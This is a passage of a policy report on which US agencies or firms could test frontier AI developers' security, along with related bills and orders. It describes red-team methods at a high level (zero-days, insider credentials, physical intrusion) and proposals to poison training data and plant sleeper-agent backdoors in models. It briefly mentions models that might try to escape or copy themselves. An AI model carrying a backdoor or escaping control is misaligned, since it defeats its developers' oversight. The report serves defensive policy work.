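| Situational Awareness | NSA "or similar" | Developers close to AGI | Intense penetration testing | Ongoing |
| METR | US government, no agency named | Companies' security systems | Red-teaming at the level of a state | On request |
| Harris and Harris, on data centres | Current and former special operators | New data centres for frontier models | Red-teaming, penetration tests and tabletop exercises | During design and construction |
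| Harris and Harris, on developers | NSA and private red teams, roles unclear | All frontier developers | Penetration tests | Not specified |
| Nevo | NSA, Cyber Command and CIA | Strategically important AI systems | Zero-days, physical intrusion, social engineering, insider credentials | Quarterly |
| Miyazono | Red teams; a new office leads the larger programme | Developers' data selection and later training | Tests for tampering | A pilot, then several years |
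| Arnold | None | Data centres for high-risk models | Government audits | Not specified |
| Harris and colleagues, executive summary | None | Advanced AI developers | Safeguards and licensing | Not applicable |
| The Cipher Brief | None | Developers of unreleased models | Guidelines and threat warnings | Regular updates |
| IAPS | CISA and NSA | Federal networks, not developers | AI-assisted penetration tests and red-teaming | Repeated rounds |

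Among these proposals, only Nevo's gives named agencies a clear instruction to attack and specifies both the methods and a schedule.

### Whether these are the right attackers

The agencies have experience as well as tools. In 1997, an NSA red team attacked the Pentagon's networks, with permission from Pentagon leaders, in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. But the team got in with tools that anyone could download, so a developer with similarly weak defences would learn just as much from a commercial team.

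The NSA may also get new AI tools early. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that in spring 2026 the NSA had access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back because of its hacking abilities, but CISA did not. Defense One (2026) reported that, as of August, the NSA's deputy director would not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. Early access would help a red team, though perhaps only until a comparable model went on sale.

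The scarcity of people with these skills is a fairly weak objection to tests at OC4 but a very strong one at OC5. RAND's figures allow a rough estimate of the staff needed. If the US assigned 100 people, the size of a typical OC4 operation, to each of five developers all year, it would need 500 people, or less than 5 percent of what a top cyber power can field at that level. Five tests on the scale of OC5 would need 5,000 people and could displace most of the country's highest-priority operations. Even at OC4, there may be a shortage of particular specialists, such as people who know how to attack AI chips.

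State operations often last a year or more, so the quarterly schedule also forces each three-month exercise to leave out the slowest work, such as getting a spy hired. Nevo's use of insider credentials partly solves this by letting the team start as if its spy already had the job, but it would not test whether the company's recruiters would have hired the spy.

Another objection is that these agencies mainly work against foreign targets, and testing a company in San Francisco would take time away from that work. The best reply is that foreign spies are already targeting the company, according to the NSA statement that Lotz reported. Operators who study Chinese intelligence abroad are also better placed to imitate it, and US companies probably use much of the same software that these operators attack there.

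Intelligence and military teams could not imitate every method a foreign state might use. China makes many of the components in US data centres, and Harris and Harris report warnings from intelligence professionals that it could tamper with them before delivery. They also say that Chinese agencies pressure researchers by threatening relatives in China. A US team could ask a developer to install a part that had been tampered with and see whether anyone noticed, but it could not ethically threaten researchers' families. Some of the most worrying methods would therefore remain untested whichever team attacked.

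The proposals also include very little detail on how the government would assign its teams. Nevo names three lead agencies but doesn't say which would be in charge, who would choose the first company or what would happen if a crisis abroad required the same people. The proposal is a short policy essay, and Nevo asks the White House's National Security Council and science office to coordinate the wider plan, so they could settle these questions. But Nevo also says that each part of the plan is worth starting before this coordination exists. If the exercises began that way, three agencies with other priorities would have to agree among themselves, and without firm staff commitments they could easily postpone a test.

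It is also unclear whether the NSA can put a developer's security first, since its own work includes breaking codes. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had asked AI firms to pause or narrow their cryptography research. Companies may not trust the NSA's testers, given an Axios report, relayed in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), that the agency's oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime".

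The hardest problem for Nevo's version is that it combines zero-days with mandatory repairs. Suppose the NSA gets into a developer's network through a flaw in a widely used operating system. If it tells the software's maker, the fix protects everyone, including the foreign targets the NSA was using the flaw against. If it keeps the flaw secret, the developer can add other defences but can't remove the weakness. An agency would therefore be tempted to save its best tools for real operations, which would make the test easier than the attack it was supposed to imitate.

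The team could avoid revealing its zero-days by asking the developer for the access they would have provided, then attacking from there. This would still test the inner defences. But a commercial team could start with the same access, so a stock of zero-days would no longer be a reason to use the NSA. The agencies' remaining advantage would be knowing how much access a foreign state could gain and what it would do next. They might be able to share some of that knowledge with outside testers who have security clearances, which is one argument for dividing the work or putting civilians in charge.

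## Who should attack: proposals for divided and civilian-led teams

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne divide the work between two kinds of attacker. Their first recommendation is that the US government fund regular exercises in which intelligence-agency teams try to break into a frontier developer's infrastructure. Specialist security firms would separately try to corrupt the developer's models. The Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department or the intelligence community would set up the programme. It would start with one or two large AI companies that volunteer and could become compulsory for some developers by the third year.

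### A break-in, then tampering

Attackers who want to corrupt a model usually have to get into the company by hacking its network, stealing a login or using an insider, and then interfere with the model's training.

Each job calls for different knowledge. Intruders need to know how to move through a network without setting off alarms. Someone corrupting a model needs to know which data shape its behaviour, and whether altered examples will get past the company's filters and still have an effect after later training. Banerjee and Aarne argue that conventional red teams are good at break-ins but usually know little about attacking machine learning, while machine-learning specialists may not be able to operate like a state. Because teams with deep expertise in both are rare, Banerjee and Aarne propose running separate exercises instead of searching for such a team. The lack of overlap in the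 review that Sinha and colleagues cited gives this argument some support.

The intelligence teams would go after training data, computing clusters and the systems used to build models. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that firms such as Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits do the tampering. These firms would start with an assumed level of access, so they would not have to break in. They would work on a replica made up of an isolated computing cluster, a copy of the training process and a representative checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training).

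The test would use a replica because tampering with a real training run could permanently ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. Banerjee and Aarne concede that a replica makes the test less realistic, and they are not confident that it remains realistic enough. They are also unsure how to test the poisoning of pre-training data, the text that a model learns from first. Later training may undo the poisoning, so a test that stopped early would prove little. If the poisoning survived and was hard to remove, the company might have to restart the run.

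The firms would begin with every advantage, including full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, and would lose some of these in each later round. Suppose they always succeed when they can rewrite any of the data used to refine a model, but are caught when they can add only a hundred examples and can't see how the filter works. The company would then know to restrict bulk changes and keep the filter's design secret, which is far more useful than a single pass or fail result.

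An exercise like this still tests the developer as long as it measures whether the company's staff and filters catch the tampering. It becomes a test of the model if the firms report only how easily a model picks up bad behaviour.

### The untested hand-over

The split leaves the step from intrusion to tampering untested. An intelligence team that reaches a server full of training data can report success and leave. It doesn't have to work out which file to change, change it without leaving a suspicious record, or stay hidden until the company uses the file. The tampering team doesn't have to do these things on the live network either, because it starts with granted access.

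The two teams' results are hard to combine. Suppose the intelligence team gets into the company in six attempts out of ten, but only two of those six reach an account that can edit training data. The tampering team, which starts with such an account, corrupts the model half the time. A complete attack would then have a 10% chance of working (0.2 × 0.5), or 5% if editing the data would expose the intruders half the time. Multiplying the teams' overall success rates would instead give 30% (0.6 × 0.5). This method can also understate the risk, since real intruders might find the source code of the company's filters on their way in, making the tampering easier than it was in the exercise.

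Two fairly easy steps could narrow this gap, though Banerjee and Aarne don't propose them. First, the intelligence team could record what access it gained, and the tampering team could start its last round from there. The firm's staff might need security clearances to read that record, because Banerjee and Aarne want the results classified. Second, the intelligence team could leave a harmless marked file among the real training data, and the company could check whether the file reached a training run.

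### A $250 million pilot on sleeper agents

Miyazono proposes a single programme that would cover both break-ins and tampering. It would focus mainly on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. A new AI Security Office would run a $250 million pilot, and Congress could later expand it into a programme costing billions.

Civilians would share control of the programme, but the Pentagon's side would select the attackers. The secretaries of defence and commerce would create the office by signing an agreement, and would choose its director together. A deputy from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would run the attacking and defending teams. A deputy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, would deal with AI companies and standards bodies. A three-member committee, chaired by the deputy secretary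 of defence, would vote on budget changes. The office would have fewer than 200 staff and would contract out about 80 percent of the work.

Attackers would test how companies select training data and refine their models by planting harmless but detectable poison in training data sources while a defending team tried to find it. The attackers would be expected to demonstrate poisoning on released models by day 180. They would also try to gain access to the companies' AI systems, model weights and the infrastructure that runs models for customers.

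Working on released models avoids some of the doubts about Banerjee and Aarne's replica, because the poison has to survive a company's actual filters and training. But a company might object that even a harmless trigger phrase is a hidden flaw in a product people rely on. The company would also need a way to tell the testers' poison from an enemy's.

The timetable is less convincing for break-ins. The office would sign contracts on day 60 and the main exercise would take place by day 150, leaving the attackers about three months to prepare, while RAND estimates that a typical OC4 operation takes a year. The exercise would also be scheduled in advance, so defenders would know when to be alert. It could still find many flaws, but it would be a poor test of whether a company would notice an unexpected intruder.

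Miyazono's pilot would also spend little on break-ins. It sets seven tasks for the attacking and defending teams and would pay two contractors $10 million each for every task. Getting into the companies' systems is one of the seven, so it would receive $20 million, or 8 percent of the pilot's budget. Each contract would match RAND's highest expected cost for a single OC4 operation, but a contractor would probably have to spread the money over several companies and would not have a state's existing tools. Some of the attacks that most resemble a spy service's work appear only in the larger programme. They include manipulating developers' staff and studying how easily and cheaply someone could tamper with the supply of computing hardware.

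Miyazono would limit the attacking to a few respected teams, with suggestions including the NSA AI Security Center, Trail of Bits, NCC Group, Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Microsoft's threat intelligence team. Microsoft is an awkward choice because it develops AI models and would be attacking its competitors. Miyazono also wants the teams to recruit people from outside the profession, such as the pseudonymous enthusiasts who are best at bypassing chatbots' restrictions. If this worked, it would produce the mixed teams that Banerjee and Aarne consider rare, and such a team could test the hand-over. But three months is not long for people from such different backgrounds to learn to work together.

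### Guidelines and a government test site

Two policy papers from 2026 give roles to many of the same agencies but focus on guidelines. In *After Mythos*, IAPS asks the White House to work with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to speed up technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The agencies and industry would also run a small trial of secure inference (running trained models under heavy protection) to find out whether advanced security measures are practical and what they cost. IAPS also wants the NSA AI Security Center to offer developers voluntary help with detecting threats, extending the kind of partnership it already has with other companies.

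IAPS asks for attack tests on federal networks but not on AI companies. Threat detection might catch real intruders in a developer's network, which a red team can't guarantee. But if the NSA finds nothing, the company still won't know whether its defences are good, nobody has tried to get in, or the intruders are well hidden.

IFP makes a more detailed proposal in *Preparing for AI Research Automation* (2026), a report on how the US should prepare for AI systems that take over AI research. Such systems would make theft more attractive, since a rival could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. IFP wants CAISI and the NSA to develop guidelines for protecting model weights, particularly at SL4 or SL5. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centres such as RAND would build a prototype computing cluster at one of those levels in a government facility.

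The government could use the cluster for sensitive work, and developers could move their weights there if the danger grew. It would also be a safer place to test models that might try to escape. IFP cites RAND's estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for an enterprise-scale version. Companies could supply the hardware for the pilot.

IFP does not propose that anyone attack the prototype, although it would be an unusually convenient target. The government would own it, so no company would have to consent, and attackers could try physical break-ins or zero-days without putting a business's customers at risk. If the guidelines failed, the agencies could rewrite them before developers spent money following them. But a good result would be only limited evidence about a frontier developer's security, because the prototype would mainly run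 finished models, while a developer also has to let its researchers change new ones every day.

Elsewhere in the same report, IFP supports attack tests on companies. Its cybersecurity recommendations include Miyazono's pilot, which it describes as a way to evaluate leading AI companies. IFP backs tests for sleeper agents and, through the pilot, some attempts to reach weights, but its own guidelines for protecting weights do not include an attack test.

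IFP also proposes dividing responsibilities among agencies. CAISI would be the government's centre for AI expertise and evaluation, the NSA would advise on companies' security, and the FBI, NSA and CIA would help developers track and mislead foreign spies. Under that plan, the NSA would be a more natural choice than CAISI to test developers.

### CAISI and Homeland Security

CAISI already has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The newest agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI is also connected to the intelligence community through a taskforce that includes experts from the NSA and the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety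 Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

But these evaluations test models. According to Reuters, they focus on risks such as the use of AI to attack American infrastructure or develop chemical and biological weapons. Staff who can judge whether a model would help a hacker may have no experience of breaking into a company. Developers also take part voluntarily, and might share less with CAISI if it started attacking their offices.

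CAISI's independence looked weaker by late 2026. Two former officials said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports. Critics worry that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think the closer connection might bring it more influence and money.

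The centre needs more than its current allocation of $10 million a year, which is the price of one attacking contract in Miyazono's pilot. IAPS and IFP both want at least $84 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise its funding. A legal mandate would help with a programme lasting several years, since a company has little reason to negotiate access with an office that might lose responsibility for the programme.

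CISA is the obvious candidate at Homeland Security. Horizon's June 2026 survey of agencies, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, describes it as running cyber defence for most of the civilian government and coordinating security guidance for 16 critical-infrastructure sectors. CISA already works with leading AI companies on cyber defence, and IAPS considers it capable of leading red-team work on federal networks alongside the NSA. But Horizon reports that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. IAPS wants the intelligence agencies to send it more usable threat information, which suggests that it doesn't get enough now.

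### Laboratories, research centres and private firms

The Energy Department's national laboratories are better placed to handle secrets. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia have classified facilities and long experience with nuclear weapons, and Horizon reports that the department's laboratories were the first places to host frontier models in classified settings. They are independently operated and also work for other agencies and clients, which gives them some distance from any one department, but they depend on AI companies for the models they host. Miyazono lists the three weapons laboratories only as possible defenders. They could build a realistic replica for a tampering exercise, but there is much less public evidence that they could imitate a foreign intelligence service breaking into a technology company.

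Most national laboratories are also federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term research for the government but are not government agencies. RAND and MITRE run others. Miyazono suggests both organisations for defensive work on infrastructure, and IFP wants RAND to help develop the secure cluster. RAND knows the subject well and could design a test or judge the results. But it also wrote the security levels, so if a company met the SL4 benchmark and still lost its weights, RAND would have to decide how much its own benchmark was at fault. Another organisation should probably review that finding.

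Private specialists have the strongest visible attacking skills outside government. Trail of Bits is on Banerjee and Aarne's list of firms for attacks on machine learning and also among Miyazono's general security firms, so the gap between the two fields may be easier to bridge than Banerjee and Aarne suggest. The main problem is that a security firm may want the developer as a customer afterwards. Government funding would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it. A private team of former intelligence operators could add knowledge of how state attackers work, but that knowledge would become outdated without continued access to classified reports.

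| Candidate | Skill most relevant to the test | Main threat to independence | Access to classified threat information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Testing models | White House influence; reliance on companies' cooperation | Some, through its taskforce with the NSA |
| Homeland Security (CISA) | Defending and testing federal networks | Partnerships with AI companies | Some, but IAPS wants more |
| National laboratories | AI research in classified facilities | Reliance on government clients and companies' models | Strong at the weapons laboratories |
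| RAND, MITRE and similar centres | Designing standards and tests | RAND would be judging its own benchmarks | Possible for staff with clearances |
| Private specialists | Break-ins and, at some firms, attacks on models | Hope of future business from developers | Only with clearances and government sponsorship |

The NSA is better equipped than any of these bodies to imitate a state. A civilian-led programme makes more sense if the organiser and the attacker are separate. CAISI could arrange access with a developer, as it already does for models. The NSA could prepare a classified account of how a particular foreign service operates, and a private team with security clearances could base an attack on it. If the developer granted the initial access, the team would not need the NSA's zero-days. This arrangement would also ease some of the companies' likely worries about letting an intelligence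 agency into their networks.

Civilian leadership has some industry support. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to evaluate models instead of the NSA, though they were not discussing break-ins. The White House has been moving in the other direction. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) assigns partnerships on AI security, which may include "joint AI red-team exercises", to the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA, but not to Commerce. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, also took charge of a new White House task force on AI in October. CAISI would therefore probably need a new instruction from the White House or Congress before it could lead such a programme.

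## What bills in Congress would have the NSA's AI Security Center do

Several bills in Congress would expand the NSA's work for AI developers, usually through its AI Security Center, which works to protect AI systems from foreign threats. Two bills from 2025, which have almost the same name, deal directly with the theft of advanced models. Both would have the Center work out how a foreign state might steal from a developer and write advice on preventing it. Neither bill mentions red teams or penetration tests. A shorter provision on the same subject, which became law in December 2025, doesn't mention them either.

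### The House bill's playbook

In June 2025 Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) (H.R. 3919), the playbook bill that Arnold supports. It would require the NSA's director, acting through the Center, to write an "AI Security Playbook" of strategies for protecting certain AI technologies from theft.

The director would decide which technologies qualify, but they must be advanced AI with abilities that would pose a grave threat to national security if the technology were stolen. The bill's examples are systems that match or exceed human experts in areas such as cyberattack, persuasion, research, and chemical, biological or nuclear matters. The bill sets no threshold for computing power or cost, so a company could not tell from the text alone whether the playbook covered its models.

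The bill covers threats from states and "other highly resourced actors" able to steal the technology. On RAND's scale, these include OC4 and OC5, and perhaps the richest OC3 gangs. Theft includes taking weights, model designs or know-how by hacking a network, using an insider, reading signals that hardware gives off or exploiting a public interface. Exploiting a public interface probably includes distillation. The bill does not cover sabotage, such as planting a backdoor without copying anything.

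A company's security team might expect three of the playbook's five required parts. In these, the NSA would identify weaknesses at AI developers and data centres, especially ones that are rare in ordinary computing; work out which models, components and insights would most help a rival; and set out ways to detect, prevent and respond to cyberattacks.

The other two parts concern the government's role. The NSA would have to consider whether any level of security would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing advanced AI. It would then analyse how that involvement would work, including a hypothetical project to build the systems in a highly secure government environment, with staff vetting, access controls, counterintelligence and emergency plans. The playbook could therefore describe the government help that RAND expected companies to need at SL5.

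To write it, the NSA would have to engage with prominent developers and researchers. Its staff would interview experts, host roundtables and panels, visit facilities where AI is developed, and review industry documents such as companies' frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities. The NSA would also have to work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to protect models from states, a description that fits RAND. The bill exempts this work from the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings, so the NSA could hold the discussions in private.

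Detailed methods and intelligence assessments could go in a classified annex, but the playbook would need an unclassified part with general guidance that companies could use. The director would report progress to the House and Senate intelligence committees within 90 days of enactment. A final report, with a public version, would follow within 270 days.

The bill also contains a clause denying regulatory power, but it applies only to the part of the playbook on security levels that need government involvement. If the NSA concluded that only the government could protect a certain kind of model, that conclusion would not authorise anyone to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it.

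### The Senate bill's guidance

Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (S. 3202) in November 2025. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* called the planned document a playbook, but the Senate text refers only to "security guidance". Young and Kelly also left out the study of government involvement and the hypothetical government project. They dropped the clause denying regulatory power too, probably because it applied only to a part they had removed. Its absence therefore gives the NSA no extra authority over companies.

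The Senate bill is broader in other respects. It covers sabotage as well as theft, and extends the guidance to the AI supply chain, which includes training data, software frameworks and the computers used to train and run models. It also calls for specific procedures to protect weights, vet staff, control network access and resist espionage. The NSA would consult CAISI and several departments as appropriate. It would also prepare classified material for briefing "service providers", which the bill does not define but which might include cloud companies. The deadlines are longer, at 180 days for the first report and 365 for the last.

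The Senate bill keeps the interviews, roundtables and visits but limits the document review to "publicly available" papers. The House bill has no such limit, so the NSA could ask a developer for its internal security plans, though the developer could refuse. Those plans would be much more useful for judging a company's defences than published frameworks, which mostly describe what a company intends to do.

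### Whether either bill allows an attack

Neither bill requires the NSA to test developers by attacking them. The NSA could meet a duty to identify "potential vulnerabilities" without a red team, by using interviews and its own intelligence. RAND did not attack any company to compile its list of 38 ways to reach a company's model weights.

The best argument that the bills authorise an attack rests on the clause about engaging developers. The interviews, visits and other activities it lists follow the word "including", so the list is not exhaustive, and a director could argue that a test the company had agreed to was another kind of engagement. But the clause also states that the purpose of engagement is to "assess and anticipate the capabilities" of advanced AI systems, which is the aim of a model test rather than a break-in.

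The visits wouldn't help much either, because NSA staff could ask who has access to the server room but would need separate permission to try to get in.

Neither bill forbids the NSA from attacking a developer's systems as a test, and the House bill's clause on regulatory power would not affect a test that a company had volunteered for. Any authority the NSA has to attack a willing developer would have to come from other laws, which neither bill changes.

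A fairly small amendment could settle the matter. It might read, "With a developer's written consent, the Director may conduct simulated attacks on its computer systems, facilities and personnel." Lawmakers would need to keep this separate from the engagement clause or widen that clause's purpose to include companies' defences. They would also need to specify the strength of the attack, because a two-week penetration test and a year-long operation at OC4 would both satisfy the wording. Lawmakers would also have to provide funding, since neither bill authorises any.

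Both bills place duties only on the government. Changing "may" to "shall" would oblige the NSA to offer tests, but developers could still refuse. To make the tests compulsory, Congress would have to require developers to take them, define which developers the requirement covered and set a penalty. That would regulate the industry, which the House sponsors took some care to avoid.

### What became law in December 2025

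Neither bill had become law by early 2026, but Congress had enacted a very similar provision in the annual defence law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) became law on 18 December 2025, a month after Young and Kelly introduced their bill. Like the Senate bill, it covers the supply chain and calls for strategies to identify, protect against, detect, respond to and recover from cyber threats. The similar wording suggests a common origin.

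The law requires the NSA's director to develop guidance on defending AI technologies from theft by "nation-state adversaries", and its detailed instructions also cover sabotage. It omits criminal groups, however well funded, and it sets no deadlines and requires no reports to Congress. If Congress had instead passed the two bills on the day it passed this law, the final report would have been due by 14 September 2026 under the House version and by 18 December 2026 under the Senate version. The NSA must publish its guidance but may do so at a classified level, so outsiders might never see some of it.

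Unlike either bill, the law also doesn't require the NSA to engage with developers. The director "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis" with companies, researchers and other agencies, so the NSA could write its guidance without talking to any developers.

This looser wording is a slightly better basis for an attack test than either bill, because the collaboration covers the "safety and security" of AI models as well as their capabilities. The NSA and a developer could plausibly agree on a small exercise to find out whether draft guidance worked. But the exercise would have to help the NSA write guidance, so the law is a poor basis for a permanent programme like Nevo's, and it gives the NSA no way to test an unwilling company.

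| | House bill (H.R. 3919) | Senate bill (S. 3202) | Law (section 6601) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | "AI Security Playbook" | Security guidance | Security guidance |
| Threats | Theft by states and other well-resourced actors | Theft or sabotage by foreign states and other well-resourced foreign actors | Theft or sabotage by hostile states |
| Study of a secure government AI project | Yes | No | No |
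| Contact with developers | Required | Required, but only public documents reviewed | Optional |
| Final report to Congress | Within 270 days | Within 365 days | None |
| Public version | Required | Required | Not required |
| Clause denying regulatory power | On one item | None | None |
| Attack tests on developers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Center's earlier publications give some idea of what such guidance might contain. Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'* describes a May 2025 document that the Center issued with other agencies on AI data security. The document recommended digital signatures to confirm authorised changes to data, records of where data came from, and trusted computing infrastructure. This is sensible advice against poisoned training data, but a developer that followed it would still not know whether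 its staff would notice a spy with a valid signing key.

### A test-bed for models

Congress had written the Center into law a year earlier, in the intelligence act for fiscal year 2025. A forerunner, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have had the Center write guidance on attacks against AI systems and run a shared research test-bed where companies and academics could study AI security. Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced that bill.

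The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615) proposes the test-bed again. The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026. Outside researchers could use the facility at a subsidised price, and could test unreleased commercial models if the owners agreed. They could publish their results unless this would expose classified or proprietary information. The NSA would use the results to give companies voluntary advice on protecting their models and on stopping foreign states from misusing them. The bill directs the NSA to use resources provided under a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, which suggests that the drafters reused older text.

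Tests of this kind examine the model, even when the subject is security. A researcher might discover that carefully chosen questions can extract information about a model's design. But because the researcher would be working in the NSA's facility, they could not discover a flaw in a developer's own servers, like the one reported at OpenAI.

Compulsory testing can have the same limitation. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit their most advanced systems to an Energy Department programme and would fine those that released a system without complying. The programme would mainly examine the dangers of the models rather than test the developers.

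### Sharing intelligence with companies

S. 4615 would also create a three-year pilot in which the Center would share intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026) describes the recipients as frontier developers, but the bill limits the pilot to those that supply AI to the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. For example, the NSA could tell them about signs of a break-in or attempts to distil or sabotage their models.

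This could make an attack test more realistic, because a company that knew how a foreign service was operating could ask its testers to copy the method. But the company could share the intelligence only with the intelligence agencies and other eligible AI suppliers, unless the NSA expressly allowed more, and many commercial red teams would not qualify. The bill would also prohibit intelligence agencies from supporting "offensive cyber operations" by private groups that act without intelligence or presidential authority. The committee probably did not mean this to cover tests that the target had agreed to, but the NSA's lawyers might want an explicit exemption before the agency briefed a private team.

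The pilot also comes closest to excluding attack tests. Its sharing arrangements must be "limited to the dissemination of intelligence and threat information", so the NSA could not use them to run test attacks on a company, but it might still do so under another authority. The NSA could consider a company's cybersecurity before admitting it, so a developer with poor defences might miss out on the warnings it most needed. The bill provides no way to check a company's cybersecurity.

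Another provision, in S. 4615, is relevant to the risk that an NSA team would use up its zero-days in a test. The government already uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. The bill would give the NSA 90 days to assess whether that process suits flaws in AI systems, including those that allow the theft of a model. The NSA would also brief Congress on whether hostile hackers who find flaws faster with AI have changed the case for disclosure. If they have, the NSA would lose less by using a zero-day against a developer and then reporting it, since someone else would probably have found the flaw soon.

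### Where the 2027 bills stand

The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 20 July. The committee announced that the bill would "codify and expand the role" of the Center and strengthen requirements to share information on AI threats, but did not explain what the larger role would involve. According to BillTrack50 (2026), the committee passed the bill by voice vote, so there is no count of the votes against it. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the meeting was closed and that the committee usually debates most of the bill in private.

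Congress put the 2025 guidance provision into the annual defence bill, and it was doing the same with the 2027 intelligence act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate defence bills by mid-October 2026. On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released a final text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which includes an intelligence act as one of its nine divisions.

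Neither chamber had passed that text when the committee released it. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reported that the House and Senate appeared to be "on different paths". The Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including temporary government funding, which the House was handling separately. Negotiators can also drop or rewrite what committees propose, so the May and July bills are not a reliable guide to the Center's eventual duties.

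A planned NSA reorganization could also affect the Center. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the agency would create five mission centres and expected to begin in October. Both 2025 bills refer to the AI Security Center "or successor office", so their duties would pass to whatever replaced it. The Senate's 2027 pilot names only the existing Center, which could cause confusion if the NSA merges it into the new AI centre.

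### Supporters' reasons and recorded opposition

The 2025 bills have supporters in both parties. LaHood's co-sponsors included John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. LaHood told Fox News that China steals data and technology as part of a plan to replace the United States, and that the US lead in AI is short. His examples were DeepSeek's alleged use of distillation and the smuggling of AI chips through Singapore. Neither involves breaking into a developer, so they are better arguments for monitoring public interfaces and enforcing export controls than for testing a company's network.

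In *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, Kelly, one of the Senate sponsors, pointed out that AI increasingly supports defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, and said the bill would prepare the NSA "to spot attacks early". But the bill's text would only have the NSA advise companies on detecting attacks, not monitor their networks or check whether they had followed the advice.

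There is still a good case for starting with guidance, because the NSA would have to learn how developers work before it could attack them sensibly, and a published standard would give testers something to test against. The Cipher Brief opinion piece compares voluntary guidelines for AI developers to the US government's biosafety manual, which recommends safe practices for laboratories. The comparison is helpful, but a foreign intelligence service, unlike a virus, can study the unclassified guidance and look for whatever it leaves out. A test could help find those gaps before a foreign service does.

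Public opposition to the Center's new duties is hard to find. Neither Fox News nor FedScoop quoted an opponent of the 2025 bills. Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Martin Heinrich and Jon Ossoff, voted against S. 4615 in committee. Wyden and Heinrich objected to certain classified activities and to the majority's refusal to debate them, and Wyden also criticised the loss of whistleblower protections and of Senate control over appointments. Neither mentioned the AI provisions in his published objections, and Ossoff published none. They may have approved of those provisions, or they may only have had more serious complaints.

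The bills may have avoided a dispute partly because they would require so little of companies. Civil liberties groups already watch the NSA's work on AI closely. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the agency in April 2024 for documents about its use of AI, according to FedScoop. A power to break into American companies that hold millions of people's conversations would give such groups far more to object to than a duty to write guidance.

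## What the executive branch has asked agencies to test

A president can give the NSA or CAISI new instructions without waiting for Congress. Presidents Biden and Trump did so several times between October 2023 and June 2026, ordering or inviting many tests of what AI models can do. Neither ordered a test of whether a developer could withstand an attack, although a memorandum that Trump signed in June 2026 would allow one.

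### The 2023 order and its reports on security

Biden's executive order of October 2023 did more than any later one to make developers account for their security. It told the Commerce Department to require companies building the most capable models to report regularly to the government (Federal Register, 2023). They had to describe how they protected training "against sophisticated threats", who owned the weights, and "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". The requirement drew on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence. At first, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological.

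The reports would have described developers' defences without testing them. A company could have reported accurately that it encrypted its weights and let only 50 people read them, and the government still wouldn't have known whether an intruder could steal a login from one of those people. The reports would have been most useful for comparing developers or for giving a red team a list of defences to attack.

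Companies also had to report the results of "AI red-team testing", which the order defined as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", such as harmful or discriminatory outputs. The duty covered only a model's performance in these tests, even though a lawyer might have argued that an attack on a data centre counted as AI red-teaming, because the order's definition of "AI system" included hardware. Until NIST wrote guidance, companies had to include any results on whether their models made biological weapons easier to obtain, found and exploited software flaws, influenced events or copied themselves.

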